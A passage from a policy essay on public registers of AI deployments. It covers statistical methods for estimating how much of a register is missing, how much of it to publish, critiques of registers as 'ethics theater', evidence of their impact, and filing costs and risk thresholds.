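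The formula also assumes a *closed population*, in which nothing enters or leaves between the two counts, but AI deployments start and stop all the time. Suppose 20 of the 90 deployments in the contracts ended last year, and their users correctly closed their register entries. Those 20 would wrongly count as unregistered. Without them, the estimated total is 120 × 70 / 45 = 187 and coverage is 64%. Contracts for software that nobody switched on cause the same error. The auditor should pick a single date and check that each deployment was in use on it.

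### Choosing organisations at random

An auditor can avoid most arguments about independence by using a random sample as the second list. Doerfler and colleagues call this an *anchor stream*. In a study of breast cancer patients in Atlanta, they compared existing reports of recurrence with a full check of medical records for 200 randomly chosen patients. The existing reports don't have to be representative, because chance alone determines who is in the sample.

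For AI, suppose a country has 1,000 licensed clinics and inspectors visit 50 of them, or one in twenty. They find 60 deployments, of which 24 are in the register, so coverage is about 40%. If the register has 480 entries for all the clinics, the auditor can estimate the total by keeping those 480 and scaling up only the 36 unregistered deployments that the inspectors found:

480 + 36 × 20 = 1,200

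With a sample this small, coverage could be anywhere from about 28% to 52%. The range would be wider if clinics tend to register either all their systems or none.

Inspectors should not look at the register before a visit, or they will find registered systems more easily than unregistered ones. Clinics should also have little warning, so that they cannot register everything just before the visit. Inspectors would still miss a nurse's private chatbot account if the nurse hid it. The method also needs a full list of organisations to draw from, which exists for clinics and government agencies but is harder to assemble for everyone who might screen tenants with AI.

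### What an auditor should publish

One coverage figure for the whole register would hide a great deal. Here is how an invented audit might report two sectors:

| | Hospitals | Private employers |
|---|---|---|
| Registered deployments | 400 | 100 |
| Estimated total, with range | 500 (450 to 560) | 1,000 (700 to 1,600) |
| Coverage, with range | 80% (71% to 89%) | 10% (6% to 14%) |
| Entries confirmed in the past year | 90% | 55% |
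| Entries with a version | 70% | 85% |
| Entries fully correct in spot checks | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Overall coverage is 33% (500 of 1,500), but it is 80% for hospitals and 10% for employers. Employers' entries include a version more often than hospitals' entries do (85% against 70%), but far fewer of their deployments are registered. The register therefore has a version for 56% of all hospital deployments (0.8 × 0.7) and less than 9% of all employer deployments (0.1 × 0.85). A provider that wanted to warn everyone using a faulty version would need to know those last two figures.

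The auditor should also say why versions are missing. Das and Guha distinguish registers that have no field for a piece of information from entries that leave the field blank. Adding a field requires changing the form, while filling in blanks requires someone to follow up with deployers. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026), which compared three years of American inventories, recommends guides that distinguish between kinds of missing answers, along with permanent identifiers and a record of every revision. With those, an auditor could also tell whether an entry is old because the system has not changed or because the deployer has stopped updating the entry.

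Spot checks have to go in both directions. Inspectors should check whether deployments listed in the register exist, and whether deployments they find on site are registered. Totals alone can mislead because missing entries and wrongly included ones can cancel out. Gjertsen and colleagues describe an older Norwegian comparison of two registers of tuberculosis deaths whose totals agreed well. When researchers matched the individual records, they found that about a third of the deaths were missing from the mortality register and about a third of those in it should not have been there.

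The auditor should publish the size of each list, the overlap between them, the date of the count and the matching rules, so that others can redo the calculation with different assumptions. If the audit left out the armed forces or staff's private accounts, the auditor should say so next to the coverage percentage.

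## How much of the register should be public, and is it worth the burden?

Regulators need full access to the register, but deciding what everyone else should see is harder.

Rotterdam's city auditors concluded that the city's public algorithm register had no clear intended audience. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper on the register, explains that its entries were too technical for some readers and not technical enough for others. The paper proposes treating a register as a gateway, with short entries that direct different readers to the details they need. A deployment register would have at least five kinds of reader.

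| Reader | What they need |
|---|---|
| Someone affected by a decision | Whether the organisation uses AI for such decisions, the product's name and where to complain |
| Investigator | The version in use on a given date, the underlying model and the logs |
| Regulator | Every record, including the scale of use |
| Deployer with a faulty version | A warning and instructions |
| Researcher or journalist | A downloadable file of all public entries, including old and deleted ones |

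The register can send warnings to deployers directly, so forward tracing works even if the public sees nothing. People affected by a decision depend much more on publication. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) reported in *AI and Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands winter 2023 2024* (2024) that only a few Dutch regulators were receiving complaints from citizens about AI. It thought one reason might be that organisations do not disclose their use of AI. A public entry would help people find out that an organisation uses AI, though they would still need the organisation's logs to learn why the software had rejected them.

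| Task | Fully public register | Closed register | Levels of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injured person identifies the product and provider | Yes | Only if an official helps | Yes |
| An investigator finds the version | Yes | Yes, with permission | Yes, with permission |
| A provider warns every listed deployer | Yes | Yes, through the register | Yes, through the register |
| Outsiders look for missing entries | Yes | No | Yes, except in restricted categories |
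| An attacker finds everyone running a faulty version | Yes | Only by breaking into the register | Only by breaking into the register |

A register that shows investigators more than it shows the public supports almost all the tracing that a fully public one does. The public could see the deployer, product, provider, purpose, people affected, dates and status. Investigators could also see versions, resellers, exact sites and where to request the logs.

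### Attackers, competitors and suspects

Suppose version 4.1 of a triage tool has a flaw that exposes patients' files. A public list of the version each clinic uses would show an attacker which clinics to target. Nobody seems to have measured how much such lists help attackers, who can sometimes identify software by probing it. Britain's transparency records already include model versions, so researchers could at least check whether anyone has misused those records.

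The public would lose little if the register withheld the current version. The register could publish the history of version 4.1 three months after the last clinic replaced it. If it published each clinic's history separately, the clinics with no recorded update would stand out as easy targets. Hiding the version gives less protection when a provider updates every customer on the same day, because anyone who knows the product can guess the version.

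Companies may also object that the register would reveal their plans and customers. The court in the Workday case accepted that publishing Workday's customer list might harm the company, and a public deployment register would let competitors compile such a list for every provider. The register could allow searches only by the deployer's name, but a competitor could still search for thousands of employers by name. Limits on automated searches would slow this but not prevent it.

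Plans for future deployments are easier to keep confidential. A bank could register a new lending tool confidentially while testing it on old cases, and the entry could become public the day the bank first used the tool on a real applicant. Drug companies already disclose more than this when they register trials of products they do not yet sell.

The police have a stronger case for secrecy, but it is stronger for some details than for others. A tax cheat gains little from knowing that inspectors use software, but could avoid the figures that trigger an inspection if he knew what they were. The Dutch national Algorithm Register describes in outline a tool that helps tax staff respond to potentially incorrect wage declarations, and another for inspecting pig farms. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement was the most common use in the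 US Department of Homeland Security's public inventory for 2025.

The Dutch competition regulator, ACM, has found a workable compromise. It lists 15 of its algorithms and rewords sensitive parts to explain how a tool works without revealing its sources or specific methods (Digital Government, *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?*, 2026). However, ACM itself decides what is too sensitive to publish, and a less open agency could use the same freedom to hide embarrassing tools.

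US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, but only 23 appeared in the public inventory, according to records released in a lawsuit and reported by Lawfare. Some of the omissions may have been lawful. The EU lists police and migration systems in a non-public section of its register, but designated authorities can at least see the entries. A register could go further by publishing the number of entries each agency withheld, the legal grounds, and the name of the outside body that checked and approved the omissions.

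### Accountability or its appearance

Some critics think registers could do harm even if they exposed no secrets. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, studied the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers when they had eight entries between them, mostly for uncontroversial services such as chatbots and parking control. Neither register covered welfare or law enforcement, where automated systems have done some of the worst damage. Amsterdam's register listed the city's own crowd-monitoring experiment but not the police's facial recognition trials in the same places.

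Cath and Jansen argue that a city can use a few harmless entries to make AI look like an ordinary utility, and so avoid debating whether it should use AI at all. They call this "ethics theater". Registration also tends to come after officials have chosen a system, when residents have less chance of stopping it. Amsterdam removed two entries from its register's homepage without a clear explanation, though at least one was still elsewhere on the site.

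The Canadian register is much larger, but Das and colleagues make a related criticism of it. Many entries leave out staff training and do not mention that the system might be wrong. The entry for a tool that checks identity documents emphasises its reliability and uses the phrase "when certain criteria are met", but does not explain how poor images or new kinds of fraud might affect it. The entry for the border agency's tool for flagging travellers does not make clear whether officers may ignore a flag.

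Das and colleagues also could not find Chinook, a widely criticised tool for processing visa and permit applications, in the register. It may be listed under another name, but an applicant who searched for Chinook after reading about it in the news would find nothing.

The twelve fields proposed earlier for a deployment record have a similar weakness, since none describes what staff do with the output. A thirteenth field should state whether staff can overrule the system, what training they receive and what they do when they doubt a result. For high-risk public uses, the register could also publish the entry a month before the system goes live to give residents time to object, though neither change would force officials to listen.

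Supporters of registers accept many of these limits. Digital Government reports Amsterdam's view that "Registration is a starting point" for discussing safeguards and whether to discontinue some systems. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) calls for continued publication. Cath and Jansen themselves call the city registers a "laudable first step". They disagree more sharply with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wrote that the mere possibility of someone watching is enough to improve how officials use AI.

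Some evidence supports a weaker version of Floridi's claim. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people in Dutch public bodies, oversight authorities and watchdog groups. The oversight authorities and watchdogs did not find the registers useful, and public bodies disclosed information selectively. But registers might still discipline the organisations that file. ACM's staff told Digital Government that registration had prompted them to update and expand their internal list of algorithms. Such a list would help ACM find a faulty tool even if the public never read its entries. These are officials' accounts of their own work, though, and they do not show that anyone was treated more fairly.

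### Has an entry ever changed anything?

The best way to settle this disagreement would be to look for cases where a register entry led to a challenge, a correction or the withdrawal of a system. Several American cases come close.

| Case | What happened | Evidence that the entry mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's cybersecurity entries | GAO found that one of the two was not AI and that the department had not ensured reliable data for the use it assessed | Fairly good: auditors checked the entries and recommended changes |
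| Immigration AI | American Immigration Council used the inventory to identify 105 active uses | Good for public scrutiny, none for a change in any system |
| ICE's Hurricane Score | ICE retired the tool | Weak: nobody has shown why |

Hurricane Score rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. ICE had used it since 2019 and marked it as retired in the 2026 inventory update. ICE also retired a tool for screening job applicants' résumés that it had started using only that January. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes a Brookings researcher who guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. Public criticism may have contributed, but the timing alone cannot show that.

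Dutch campaigners did not need a register to win a well-known court case against a welfare fraud detection system. The system predated Amsterdam's register, and the government had disclosed little about how it worked. Cath and Jansen doubt that the city would have listed it even if the register had existed.

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a person harmed by AI used a register entry to win a correction. That is a serious gap in the case for public registers, but such cases could go unrecorded because complainants rarely have to explain how they learned about a system. Complaint forms could include a question about whether the register helped, and deployers could have to state whether they retired a system because of a complaint, an audit, poor performance or a replacement product. If a well-filled register had led to no complaints, audits or corrections after several years,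 the critics would have the better argument about its public part.

The part used for warnings needs a different test, because a register might sit idle for years before a serious fault makes it valuable. Its staff could send a test warning once a year and count how many deployers confirmed it within 48 hours. If only 60 of 200 did, the register would have failed at forward tracing, even if its entries looked complete.

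### What filing costs

No government seems to have published how long an entry in an AI register takes to complete or what it costs. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that a package of proposed changes could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package also covers other digital rules, including those on data, cookies and cybersecurity reports, so the figure is almost no help in estimating the cost of AI registration.

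An invented example can at least show which numbers matter. Suppose each of 260 clinics spends two hours registering a triage tool and half an hour confirming the entry in each of the next four years. If staff time costs $75 an hour, the clinics spend:

260 × (2 + 4 × 0.5) × $75 = $78,000

That is $300 per clinic over five years, leaving out the costs of the provider and the register's staff.

Suppose a faulty version causes one serious injury a week for every 100 clinics that use it. Without the register, the provider takes four extra weeks to reach 129 of the clinics, and the delay would cause about 129 × 0.01 × 4 = 5 injuries. With a 20% chance of such a fault during the five years, the register would prevent about one injury on average, for $78,000. With a 1% chance, it would cost about $1.5 million per injury prevented. Registration is therefore much easier to justify for a triage tool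 than for software that sorts email.

Not knowing where AI is in use causes other problems too. EFF (2026) sued the US agency that runs Medicare for records about a multi-state programme that uses AI to evaluate requests for medical care. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued for records on the Trump administration's use of tools from the software company Palantir. A basic public entry could have given these groups the simplest facts without a lawsuit, though it would not have answered all their questions. FedScoop reported that ICE used a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. Someone whose words the tool mistranslated during that year could not have learned from the inventory that it was in use.

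### Thresholds by risk and size

Industry groups want to remove entries they think do little for safety. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) argues that providers should not have to register systems that are in a high-risk category but qualify for an exemption. Lawmakers kept that duty. This was the better choice for tracing, because an authority can use even a short entry to find out whom to ask about a system.

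The American inventory shows what can go wrong when an agency's own risk rating determines how much it must file. FedScoop found that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact and erased the answers it had already given about safeguards. The agency gave no reason for the downgrade. ICE moved a licence plate reader from deployed back to pilot and also removed its safeguard answers, though those had only read "in-progress". A register should keep the basic fields and the old answers even if the risk rating changes, and require a written reason for any downgrade.

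Thresholds based on company size can also miss dangerous systems, since a company with five employees can sell software that screens a million tenants. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes plans to extend some relief under the AI Act from small companies to somewhat larger ones. Such relief makes sense for paperwork, but a register would do better to set thresholds by how many people a system affects and how badly it could hurt them. A small clinic using AI to decide which patients need urgent care should still be in the register, though a large hospital group could reasonably have to report more, including how many cases it handles each month and the results of its own checks.
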